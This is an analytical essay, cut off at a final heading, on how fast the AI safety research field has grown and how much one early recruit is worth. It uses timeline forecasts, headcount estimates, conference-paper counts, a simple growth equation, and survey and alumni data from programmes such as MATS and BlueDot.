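Several prominent AI forecasts moved to much earlier dates during 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, regularly estimates when AI will take over AI development. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of software engineering at a leading AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group's dates moved only slightly earlier.

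Then METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They count AI researchers as superhuman once a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

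Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was under 4% in the group's most aggressive model. Such a big surprise is a reason to take the new evidence seriously and to be cautious about the new date. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it assumes a later date or has no fallback in case things take longer.

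Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the evidence behind the short forecasts. Using data from inside AI companies, he finds that AI at Google succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes. For OpenAI, the task length is about 16 minutes after his own adjustment. Task lengths estimated from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This is good evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work today, but Naam acknowledges that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. How soon the gap closes depends on how fast performance on real tasks improves, and he finds that it is improving much more slowly than the forecasts assumed.

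Forethought considers three dates for the full automation of AI research, the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The table uses these dates as deadlines, again with a ceiling of 10,000 and a = 0.2. It compares someone who joined a field of 50 at the start of 2015 with someone who joins a field of 1,000 at the end of 2026. Multipliers are in brackets.

| Deadline (end of year) | Researcher-years from a recruit of 2015 | Researcher-years from a recruit of 2026 |
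|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 59 (4.5) | 1.1 (1.1) |
| 2035 | 247 (12) | 17 (1.9) |
| 2045 | 711 (23) | 41 (2.1) |

A deadline in 2027 leaves a new recruit almost no time to recruit anyone else. The recruit of 2015 has already had most of thirteen years, so early recruiting keeps about a quarter of the value it would have with a deadline in 2035. The ceiling matters more for new recruits than it did in 2015, because the field is already a tenth of the way to it. With a deadline in 2045, a new recruit would add 219 researcher-years without the ceiling, instead of 41.

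The deadline may come later than the automation of AI research, because people may still be able to affect the outcome by directing automated researchers or through politics. A deliberate slowdown would also add years. Forethought notes that if controlled, human-level AI is available for long enough, donors could hire almost any number of AI workers. The number of trained people would then limit safety research much less, and the later years of the multiplier would be worth less.

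### Recruiting when AI may soon do the research

The table also assumes that recruits do useful research from the day they join. Most need training first, so short timelines reduce the value of recruiting more than the table shows. Suppose a full-time recruiter brings in p people a year and each takes d years to become useful. If the recruits don't recruit others, another year of recruiting beats a year of research only if the time left is more than about d + 1/p years. If each recruit needs a year of training, this threshold is three years for someone who recruits one person every two years, and about fourteen months for an organizer whose programme adds five people a year who would not otherwise have joined. If the recruits are school students who need five years, the threshold is more than five years however many of them join.

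People in the field disagree mainly about d. One commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that maybe half of those who begin serious work on AI safety in the coming year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. If so, d is effectively infinite for half the newcomers, and the commenter would therefore put less effort into the earliest stages of recruiting. Another commenter objected that most of what safety workers achieve comes from helping people understand the situation, and very little from their research. The first commenter agreed that the argument applies much less to policy and communications, but replied that people who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators.

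Bergal accepts that short timelines weaken the case for work with much younger people, such as high school students. She thinks most other capacity-building still looks very good on very short timelines, because many people, including some university students, have gone from first getting involved to doing useful work in under a year. She works for the largest funder of such programmes and has seen many careers up close, but her examples don't show how long people take on average, and those who become useful fastest are also the most likely to have entered the field without a programme's help. Forethought, however, thinks outreach to both college and high school students is much less valuable if AI research is automated by 2027.

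On a short timeline, it makes most sense to recruit people who already have useful skills. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Luisa Rodriguez appeals to listeners of the 80,000 Hours podcast to switch to AI safety now, because 2027 could be the last year in which most people can make a difference. She is arguing for one more year of work from each person, and her argument would hold even with a multiplier of exactly 1. If the deadline turns out to be 2035 instead, the same people will have had nine years to recruit others.

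## How fast the field grew, and how much of the growth came from within

Stephen McAleese has estimated the size of the AI safety field twice, and the figure of 21% growth a year comes from his second estimate. For the first, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he listed the organizations he knew of and estimated how many people at each one worked full time on reducing existential risk from AI. He used staff pages where he could, asked employees, counted people who had written safety publications, and fell back on LinkedIn. He estimated that there were 277 technical researchers (range 99 to 558), who do machine-learning or conceptual research, and 86 non-technical ones (range 41 to 203), who mostly work on policy and governance. He rounds these to 300 and 100.

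Other writers in 2022 estimated that there were between 100 and 200 technical researchers. In January 2023, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* averaged three estimates, but McAleese's was one of them, so the average is only a partial check on his estimate.

The second count, McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), found 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organizations and about 500 non-technical FTEs at 49, or about 1,100 altogether. He fitted exponential curves to the years 2010 to 2025, which give growth of 21% a year in technical FTEs and 24% a year in technical organizations. The numbers rose little before 2020 and quickly afterwards, which the fitted rates obscure. For the non-technical side he fitted a straight line but still describes growth as about 30% a year. A straight line has no constant percentage rate, so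 that figure is a rough average at best.

His 2022 model had technical staff growing by 28% a year and predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he counted that year. That is quite good for a three-year forecast, but he did much worse on organizations. In 2022 he listed about 20 technical organizations and expected 40 by 2029. His 2025 list has 39 that were founded in 2022 or earlier. So his 2022 list missed nearly 20 organizations that already existed, and the 2025 list presumably has gaps too.

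### Who is missing and who shouldn't be there

The most serious objection came from a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who argued that McAleese was counting people who work at AI safety organizations rather than everyone who works on AI safety. He said that plenty of academics study safety full time without using the label, and that Chinese groups were largely absent from the count, including some that do use it. McAleese counted 10 people at the Berkeley center, while the researcher put the number at about 18. McAleese agreed with much of this. His count would leave out someone who spends half the week on alignment and half on ordinary language-model research. He had used an AI research tool to find organizations, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites.

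The non-technical estimates err in the other direction, toward overcounting. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge pointed out that it studies a broad range of questions about AI, and that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff work on risks from very advanced systems. The count for the Ada Lovelace Institute probably has the same problem. McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant fraction for each organization and may have guessed too high.

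Twelve organizations appear on both of McAleese's non-technical lists. He counted 76 people at them in 2022 and 166 in 2025, growth of about 30% a year. His headline totals of 100 and 500 would mean 71% a year. Most of the difference comes from organizations that weren't on the 2022 list, and about 100 of the 500 people work at ones that already existed then. Even 30% is too high if the Leverhulme Centre went from 4 people to 25 mostly because he counted more generously in 2025.

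No newer count of the whole field seems to exist. The best indication from 2026 is an estimate by the field-building organizations Kairos and Constellation, reported by 80,000 Hours. They expect programmes to train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows this year, plus about 300 fellows outside research. The research fellows alone would number more than three times the technical FTEs that McAleese found. If one in five of them went on to a full-time technical job, the field would gain 400 people in a year. Either most fellows don't find such jobs, or many attend several programmes, or the field now grows much faster than 21%. The first two explanations probably account for most of the difference, because these fellowships are often short.

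### The growth rate rests on a guess about the past

McAleese knows roughly how many people each organization employs now and when it started, but not how many it employed in between, so his estimate of the growth rate depends on what he assumes about those years.

For his 2025 curve, he assumed that every organization had had its present staff since its founding. DeepMind therefore has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began, out of a world total of 50. Totaling his table this way for each year and fitting an exponential gives growth of 21% a year, the same as his figure. In 2022 he had assumed instead that each organization grew steadily from zero. Applying that assumption to the 2025 table gives 31% a year.

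| Year | Technical FTEs if staff never changed | Technical FTEs if staff grew steadily from zero | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 | 7 | |
| 2015 | 56 | 22 | |
| 2017 | 110 | 35 | about 30 |
| 2020 | 154 | 70 | about 50 |
| 2022 | 386 | 132 | 100 to 300 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | |

McAleese collected the other estimates in 2022, along with his own. The 2017 figure comes from Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours and the 2020 figure from a Vox article. Both are much closer to what steady growth would give, so the true rate since 2010 is probably nearer 31% than 21%.

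The growth rate could be even higher, since going from Todd's 30 people in 2017 to 604 in 2025 takes growth of about 45% a year. 80,000 Hours gives a larger figure for technical and non-technical work together: 3000% over the same eight years, or about 54% a year. But its sources are Todd and McAleese, so it isn't separate evidence. It also compares a strict early estimate with a generous later one, so some of the growth is just a change of definition.

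One reader thought the curves for 2025 looked more like an S than an exponential, which would mean the field was already nearing a ceiling. McAleese answered that it was only September, so the data did not yet include organizations that would appear later in the year. A better answer is that the method counts every organization at its present size from the start, so the total grows only when new organizations appear, and hiring at existing ones is missed. The totals in the second column of the table rise by 50% a year from 2020 to 2023 and then by only about 8% a year over the next two years. That slowdown might be real, but the method would show a similar one even if Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had doubled their safety teams in those two years.

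### Counting papers instead of people

Counting conference papers is a way to check the field's growth without relying on anyone's list of organizations. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences from their titles and abstracts. The study mainly examines how rarely safety researchers deal with harm to Black people, which required a count of safety papers. It defines safety research narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

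Silva found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so the number more than doubled each year on average. The conferences nearly tripled in size over this period, but that explains little of the rise. Safety's share of papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4%. If it had stayed at 0.5%, there would have been about 100 safety papers in 2025.

The classification seems accurate enough to show a trend this strong. A second language model agreed with 98% of the decisions about whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, and with 85% of those about whether that concern was central to the paper. But the sorting used only titles and abstracts, where authors may mention safety because it has become fashionable.

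Most of these papers are on topics that an ordinary machine-learning researcher might choose anyway. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, makes up 35% of the safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Red-teaming, or attacking models to find their weaknesses, makes up 19%, and alignment training 18%. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or control, which means keeping an untrusted AI system from doing damage. People who worry about extinction publish much of their work outside conferences, so that count understates their work. Even so, a paper count that doubles every year clearly covers a different group of people from McAleese's list.

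The rest of AI research gives a baseline. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, or growth of about 26% a year. The true rate is a little lower, because one of the five held no conference in 2014. Silva's ten conferences grew by about 24% a year from 2020 to 2025. If the staff of safety organizations grew by 21% a year, they grew slightly more slowly than AI research as a whole, and no special recruiting effort is needed to explain it, because a constant share of AI research would have grown at least as fast. If they grew by 31% a year, or if we count only the years since 2020, they grew faster than the baseline, and it makes sense to ask why.

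### One equation for two kinds of growth

The field can grow because its members bring people in, or because something happens in the world that would have brought them in anyway. If the field has N members, then

N' = aN + E

where a is the internal growth rate and E is the outside inflow, the people who join each year because of news, company hiring or public money, whatever earlier members did. The observed growth rate g is N' divided by N, so

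g = a + E/N

Imagine a second field that is identical except for having one more member at the start. Both fields receive the same outside inflow, so E cancels out when we subtract one equation from the other. The difference between the two fields, D, then follows

D' = aD

The one extra person becomes e^(at) people after t years, however large E is. The effect of an early recruit therefore grows at the internal rate a, not the observed rate g. Using 21% in the exponential formula for a recruit's value assumes that E is zero.

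The earlier figure of 30 researcher-years in ten years holds only if all of the 21% annual growth is internal. If only a third of it is, one recruit leads to about 14 researcher-years, including the recruit's own 10. Over twenty years, the total is 232 researcher-years if all the growth is internal and 40 if a third is. The table gives the ten-year totals for three observed growth rates, because the rate is also uncertain.

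| Observed growth a year | None of it internal | One third internal | Half internal | Two thirds internal | All internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 10 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 30 |
| 31% | 10 | 16 | 21 | 28 | 51 |
| 45% | 10 | 20 | 29 | 44 | 108 |

If only a third of the growth is internal, the growth rate makes little difference, and the recruit is worth between 14 and 20 researcher-years in every row. The multipliers are large only when growth is fast and the internal share is high.

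Headcounts can't show how much of the field's growth came from within, because very different histories can produce the same total. Technical FTEs rose from 154 in 2020 to 604 in 2025. Assuming no one left, members could have caused all of that growth by expanding the field by 31% a year, or they could have expanded it by 7% a year while about 65 people a year arrived from outside. One extra member in 2020 would have become nearly four people by 2025 in the first case, but only 1.4 in the second.

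The slow decade before 2020 doesn't settle the value of a, the field's internal growth rate. If outsiders only ever add people, the field can't grow more slowly than a. Assuming that staff never changed, technical FTEs grew by about 12% a year from 2010 to 2020. If a was the same throughout, it was at most 12%, and a recruit led to at most about 19 researcher-years in ten years. Assuming steady growth from zero, though, growth was about 26% a year, and the limit rules out very little. There is also no reason for a to stay the same. MATS, BlueDot and most of the grant programmes didn't exist in 2015, so a member in 2022 may have found it much easier to turn an interested friend into a colleague.

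### Before ChatGPT

The timing of the growth is the best evidence that a substantial share of it came from within the field. Technical safety organizations had started to multiply before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Of the 604 technical FTEs on McAleese's list, 227 work at organizations that began in 2021 or 2022, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and MATS. Some of them joined later, but the organizations that hired them already existed.

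Funding also grew early. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which assembles 323 dated events in the field's history up to June 2026, shows Open Philanthropy's annual spending on technical safety rising from about $1.2 million in 2015 to a peak of $81.7 million in 2021. Spending was $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was a single grant to OpenAI. The public was not yet paying much attention to chatbots in 2021, and the people who decided on these grants had mostly been persuaded by the arguments of earlier members of the field.

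Writing on alignment grew quickly in the same years. In a comment under *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese cites a study that found fewer than 20 new preprints and Alignment Forum posts in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. Posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers share their work, grew much faster than preprints. McAleese dates the forum's start to 2018, so the 2017 figure is misleadingly low. Still, if the field's growth had come mainly from outside, it would more likely have shown up in preprints first.

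Language models were already improving by then, which weakens the argument somewhat. OpenAI published GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's models, in 2020, the year McAleese's curves turn upwards. Machine-learning researchers noticed it, though few members of the public did. The *Genealogy* describes 2020 and 2021 as the years when it became clear that powerful AI would probably come from large neural networks, and the field turned to studying real models. Some of the people who joined in 2021 would have come because of GPT-3 even if nobody in the field had talked to them. Others were already worried and had been waiting for something concrete to work on.

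### After ChatGPT

From 2023 the outside causes are much easier to see, and governments are the clearest case. McAleese lists 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. None of these bodies existed before 2023, and together they account for about one in eight of everyone he counted. His curve for non-technical work also turns upwards around 2023.

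The *Genealogy* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. It lists about $764 million in grants across the field's history, of which at least $309 million came from government programmes, the largest being Britain's. Investors, who expect a return, have put about another $268 million into safety start-ups. The same collection includes 24 new organizations from 2024, more than from any other year.

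The collection's compiler warns that it covers the most recent years in far more detail than the early ones, so some of the apparent growth comes from more thorough collecting. Many of the new organizations it names, such as Goodfire, Transluce and Palisade Research, are also on McAleese's list, so the two sources don't confirm each other. The government budgets are easier to trust because they are public.

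It is harder to say whether government institutes count as outside inflow. 80,000 Hours argues that concern about AI safety drew governments' attention and led to the creation of the British and American institutes. If so, the early members who made governments take the subject seriously deserve some credit for those 85 jobs. But this growth doesn't compound in the way the equation describes, because one more researcher in 2015 would not have made the institutes slightly larger, as one more recruiter slightly increases the number of recruits. A few people may have made a large difference, while most members made none. Including the jobs in *a* would spread the credit evenly over the whole field and overstate what a typical recruit did.

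Company hiring is just as ambiguous. McAleese attributes 90 technical FTEs to four AI companies, with the largest group, 40, at Anthropic. Companies need their products to work as intended, so they would have hired some of these people anyway. It is unclear how many of them would have called their work safety research and aimed it at future systems.

### Academics with their own reasons

Outside causes probably explain more of the growth in university research than in any other part of the field. In a 2024 discussion, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that safety work in academia had grown faster than the new organizations connected with effective altruism, and that the true total could be much higher than his model implied.

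Silva's figures fit this. The number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, growth of more than 260% in one year. Nobody can recruit and train people that fast, so nearly all of those papers must have come from people already in machine learning who changed topics, or whose existing topic came to count as safety. Once most researchers were working with language models, studying how to make one refuse a harmful request was an ordinary project. The *Genealogy* shows something similar for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers. Its count of papers on the method rises from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, by which time the method was standard practice and hardly anyone considered it a safety topic.

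Broader definitions make the academic share look larger still. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a trained classifier to search hundreds of millions of articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The yearly number rose 312% over that period, or about 33% a year. But the definition is very wide. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* includes any research on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in the real world, which would cover plenty of work on self-driving cars.

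ETO's *AI safety* page shows that research output grew by 66% in the United States, 119% in Britain, 365% in China and 1,481% in India between 2019 and 2024. Effective altruism and the rationalist community are strongest in the United States and Britain, so if their recruiting had driven this kind of research, one would expect it to have grown fastest there. India started from a small base, and the page leaves out articles published only in Chinese, but the pattern still suggests that most academic safety research in the broad sense has little to do with the early recruits.

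*You should go to ML conferences*, a 2024 post, guesses that the big conferences have two to three times as much relevant safety work as the forums and other channels safety researchers usually follow, although it is harder to pick out. But someone who thinks the hardest problems concern systems that don't exist yet will expect little help from researchers working on other problems. If each of Silva's 1,282 papers from 2025 took one researcher-year, they would represent about twice as many people as McAleese's 604, even before counting anyone who didn't get into a conference. If a year of this work is worth a fifth as much as a year of work aimed directly at future risks, it adds the equivalent of about 250 FTEs. Some of those people are already on McAleese's list, so the real addition would be smaller.

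Some of this growth did depend on early members, though. The *Genealogy* counts about 34 interpretability papers in 2020 and 657 by 2025, while the field's philanthropists spent only about $1 million on the subject in itemized grants. That rules out grants as the main cause. But the surge followed work by Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, including his 2020 "Circuits" articles. Other researchers may have taken up the subject because they read him. If so, a member of the field caused a good part of the growth by doing research that other people wanted to extend. Some of the annual doubling, perhaps a lot of it, belongs in a rather than E.

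### What would have happened without field-building

80,000 Hours makes the fullest case that a large share of the growth came from within. It argues that, even with the surge of interest in AI, the safety field wouldn't have grown nearly as much without active field-building. Part of its evidence is a survey of people in the field. It also argues that this makes intuitive sense because many people already worry about AI, so anyone who presents the arguments well and offers a next step doesn't have to start from scratch.

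80,000 Hours is itself a field-building organization, and it doesn't estimate the share. Its second argument is still a good one, and it suggests that the equation is too simple, because news and recruiters seem to multiply each other's effects. Suppose that ChatGPT makes 100 people a year willing to switch careers. Without help, 20 of them would go into safety research, but with courses, fellowships and grants, 60 do. The field would lose 40 recruits a year without the field-builders and all 60 without ChatGPT. Adding the two contributions gives 100 recruits, when there were only 60.

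The 40 is the relevant number for estimating the value of an early recruit, because ChatGPT was coming regardless. That is a reason to set the internal share higher than one would after asking people whether they joined because of the news. But the 40 is the effect of the whole field-building effort, and the equation uses the effect of one more person. An extra organizer would add very few of those 40 if the courses already had room for everyone who wanted a place, while an extra mentor could add several if mentors were scarce.

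For the technical organizations that McAleese counts, an internal share of growth between a third and two thirds seems more plausible than either extreme. The early start and the philanthropic money make a share below a third hard to believe, but members are unlikely to have caused nearly all the growth, given government hiring, the interest that language models created and the general growth of AI research. This range gives 14 to 20 researcher-years per recruit over ten years if observed growth is 21%, and 16 to 28 if it is 31%. The internal share is probably much lower for academic safety research.

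People also leave the field. McAleese's counts show only the net change, and the internal growth rate is a net rate too. Suppose the field grows by 21% a year while 10% of its members leave, so that new arrivals equal 31% of the field each year. If members are responsible for a third of those arrivals, they bring in about 10% a year, only enough to replace those who leave. The internal growth rate is then close to zero, and a recruit leads to about 10 researcher-years in ten years instead of 14. To account for a third of the net growth, members would have to be responsible for more than half of the arrivals. Surveys that ask people how they got into AI safety measure arrivals, so the share they report is higher than the share of growth that came from within, unless hardly anyone leaves.

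## What surveys, training programmes and founders show

Coefficient Giving ran two surveys of this kind, in 2020 and 2023, and Bergal published results from the later one in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Her team surveyed 329 people who were working to prevent global catastrophes or seemed fairly likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff of the main safety organizations and promising people early in their careers. Each listed the four most important influences on their career without prompting, so some answers were things like "my partner" or "inherent curiosity".

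60% of them named at least one programme or organization that Bergal's team was funding. The table gives the most common answers and a few others relevant here.

| Influence | People who named it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
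| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Online AI Safety Fundamentals course | 5 | 2% |

Bergal acknowledges the survey's flaws. Her team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organizations, and people found that way are more likely to credit field-building. Respondents also knew that a funder was asking, which may have brought its grantees to mind. Her team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data, but the published figures are uncorrected. Those figures mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and very small, so its 2% is weak evidence of its effect today. The respondents also worked on other catastrophic risks besides AI, and the survey left out people who met the same influences but went into other work.

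Even with a perfect sample, 60% would be the share of careers that these programmes caused only if every named programme had been indispensable. If each of a person's four influences deserves equal credit, the programmes' share could be as low as 15%. For the field as a whole, four answers from each of 329 people make 1,316, and the influences in Bergal's full list account for 426 of them, or about a third. Nearly all of those influences are people or organizations in AI safety or effective altruism. Some of the rarer answers must be too, so with equal credit the field's share in this sample is probably a little more than a third.

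The survey also captures only direct influences. Someone who joined through a university group will name the group, but probably not the writer who inspired its student founders. So the 11% for Yudkowsky leaves out much of the indirect influence that a compounding model is supposed to count.

### Following careers back

Individual career histories fill part of this gap. Bergal asked several people whose work she thinks is valuable how they came to do it. She says she cherry-picked them to some extent. Most got involved in 2022 or earlier.

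Ryan Kidd's story connects to Marius Hobbhahn's. At school, Kidd read the website LessWrong and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction. During a physics PhD he helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland, and Ord's book *The Precipice* convinced him that AI was the most pressing risk. He took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, which became BlueDot Impact, and applied without success to two research institutes. Then he joined the pilot round of MATS. Kidd says on the podcast Into AI Safety that the pilot had only five participants, and that the organizers picked them from the AI Safety Fundamentals course. They spent six weeks in a part-time online reading group and two months on research projects.

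Kidd sent the organizers a document on how he would improve the programme, and they invited him to help run the next round. He has led MATS with a colleague since late 2022. Hobbhahn arrived a few months later and says he used the programme to work out a research plan, run experiments and find Apollo's first staff. His mentor, Evan Hubinger, encouraged him to start the organization. Hubinger had also mentored the pilot round, and his writing had influenced Kidd. Apollo was founded less than two years after the programme began with five people in the winter of 2021–22.

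The earlier part of Hobbhahn's path was much slower. After receiving *Superintelligence* in 2015, he studied computer science and cognitive science, then started a PhD in machine learning to prepare for safety work. He began safety research only in 2022, when his grant settled his worries about money and a stable career. Persuasion alone had produced no research for about seven years. Anyone who counts him as a 2015 recruit should subtract those years from the total.

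Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, read the same fan fiction at 14 and later joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge. He expected to go into finance. A careers call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to try AI safety before he was certain about it, and put him in touch with people doing the work. He nearly accepted a job at Jane Street, a trading firm, but did three safety internships instead, the first of which he calls useless in terms of impact. Anthropic then hired him, and Chris Olah became his mentor. He later became a mentor at MATS. Kidd recalls that Nanda had few papers and little mentoring experience when he first approached him, but now ranks him among the most impactful mentors and field-builders in AI safety. Nanda's case is stronger evidence of a real effect than most, because his likely alternative had nothing to do with AI safety.

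A student group at Harvard appears in three of Bergal's other stories. Gabriel Wu arrived as a freshman, before any formal AI safety group existed, and joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He went on to an interpretability bootcamp and an internship at Redwood Research, became director of the student group after others graduated, and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Adam Kaufman joined the group's reading course, met Redwood's chief executive at one of its retreats, and now works at Redwood. Max Nadeau had worried about AI since high school but did not know that anyone worked on the problem until he met the safety community at Harvard. He now helps Coefficient Giving make grants for technical safety research, which gives him some influence over who else can join the field.

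These stories are strong evidence that compounding sometimes happens, but they can't show how often. Every researcher was influenced by someone, so tracing back from any successful founder will turn up a series of influences. The proper way to measure how often compounding happens is to start with everyone who entered a programme and count how many became researchers and how many brought in others.

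### Two thousand applicants, 120 places

MATS is the best-documented of the training programmes. By Kidd's figures, applications from would-be fellows grew 1.8 times a year, against 1.25 times for working researchers. Applications from would-be mentors grew 1.5 times a year, though one copy of his post gives 2.2. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). The acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100% to 27% by the round planned for early 2026.

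More recent data suggest slower growth in applications. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications rose from 1,184 for summer 2024 to 2,210 for summer 2026, a factor of about 1.4 a year. Kidd may have counted unfinished applications, which would explain some of the difference. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants in 2026 said they had applied before, so about a quarter of the pool was not new. The gap between 1.4 and 1.25 is much smaller than the one Kidd describes, but interest still seems to be growing faster than the field's ability to use it.

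For the summer of 2026, MATS (2026) cut those 2,200 applicants to about 600 for the final stage and made around 120 offers. It has about 100 mentors for each cohort, or roughly one per fellow, so it can't grow much without more mentors. MATS turned away almost three quarters of the people who applied to be mentors for the early 2026 round, so it could expand by lowering its standards for them. Whether that would do more good than harm is part of the dispute over quality.

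Many of the rejected applicants would probably have done about as well as some of those who got in. In three earlier cohorts, application information explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in the ratings mentors later gave their fellows. A good score on a standard coding test made admission more likely but had no relation to those ratings. These figures make selection look somewhat more random than it was, because only admitted fellows get ratings and they are more alike than the whole pool, and because very weak applications almost never interested a mentor. Still, there are clearly plenty of capable applicants near the cutoff.

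When training places will be filled anyway, persuading one more person to apply adds very little, because the new applicant either takes a place from somebody nearly as good or doesn't get in. Someone who becomes a good mentor or raises the money for another cohort adds places. A recruit's multiplier therefore depends heavily on which of these they go on to do.

The shortage has also changed over time. Kidd recalls on Into AI Safety that money for field-building was plentiful in the summer of 2022 and many people moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, but very few found jobs. He thinks they were about two years too early. Around 2024, 29% of alumni who answered a MATS survey were doing independent alignment research, while 49% were working or interning on alignment. Independent work suits some researchers, but a share that large suggests there were not yet enough jobs.

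### What became of the fellows

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the area. According to an earlier MATS announcement, figures of this size cover people who graduated before 2025.

The 2024 survey found a similar share, with 78% of the 72 alumni who replied doing alignment work of some kind. But only 46% of the alumni from the first four programmes had replied, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were doing alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably below 78%, because people who are still in the field have more reason to answer. MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It treats the results as an upper bound on its impact because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part.

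*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses LinkedIn profiles rather than a survey. Christopher Clay went through the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that around 80% were still working in AI safety. He judged this quickly, by eye and with AI tools, and had no formal definition of safety work. Commenters were surprised that the share was so high. People who have left the field may also be less likely to keep the fellowship on their profile.

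Clay also found that 139 of the 647, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. This is a minimum, because people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. Programmes expect to train 2,000 research fellows in 2026, and repeat attendance probably explains some, but not most, of the gap between that number and the size of the field.

None of this shows what the fellows would have done otherwise. MATS asked about that, but only in general terms. Of those who replied, 78% said that one of their publications would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the programme, but "possibly" could mean almost any likelihood. About a quarter said that MATS had sped up a publication, by more than six months in 10% of cases. And 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that they were very determined to do this work and might have found another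 way into the field.

In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, while a stronger résumé partly helps one candidate win a job that another would have done almost as well. It also saves employers time in finding good people.

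BlueDot has better information on what people intended to do beforehand. Of the 342 people it accepted onto a course in 2022, 18 were already working on AI safety. Two years later, 123 were. Only 20 of the additional 105 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and BlueDot believes that most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already had tentative plans to enter it, and they say the course sped them up.

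Suppose that all 20 would never have joined, that the course brought the other 85 in a year early, and that all 105 stay for ten years. The course then added 285 of their 1,050 researcher-years, or about 27%. This estimate is generous, since ChatGPT appeared later that year and would have drawn in some of the 20 anyway. Still, the 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed for BlueDot looks cautious if BlueDot judged its own alumni fairly.

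Programmes could test this with their rejected applicants. Most of them score applications, so they could follow the people just above and just below the cutoff and count, usually from LinkedIn, how many in each group work in AI safety eighteen months later. Because MATS's scores predict performance so poorly, the two groups should be quite similar, and any large difference would mostly be the effect of the programme. None of the leading programmes seems to have published such a comparison. AI Safety Camp, one of the oldest, has the same problem as the others, because it attracts people who are already interested and might have progressed in the field without it.

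Such a comparison would measure the effect on the weakest people admitted, while much of a programme's value may come from two or three outstanding ones, though those are also the people most likely to have succeeded without help. It also wouldn't show whether an employer who hired a fellow could have hired someone just as good. To find that out, programmes would have to ask employers who else was on the shortlist.

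Compounding also requires recruits to help others join. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded something, and a few, like Kidd, run programmes. The Pathfinder Fellowship, which trains students to build AI safety groups at universities, is less encouraging. 80,000 Hours reports that most participants have gone into research so far, although their experience suits them to field-building. If that happens even among people who chose a fellowship for organizers, the average recruit probably brings in few others. Research may still attract newcomers, and researchers can become mentors, but that takes years.

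### The case for founders

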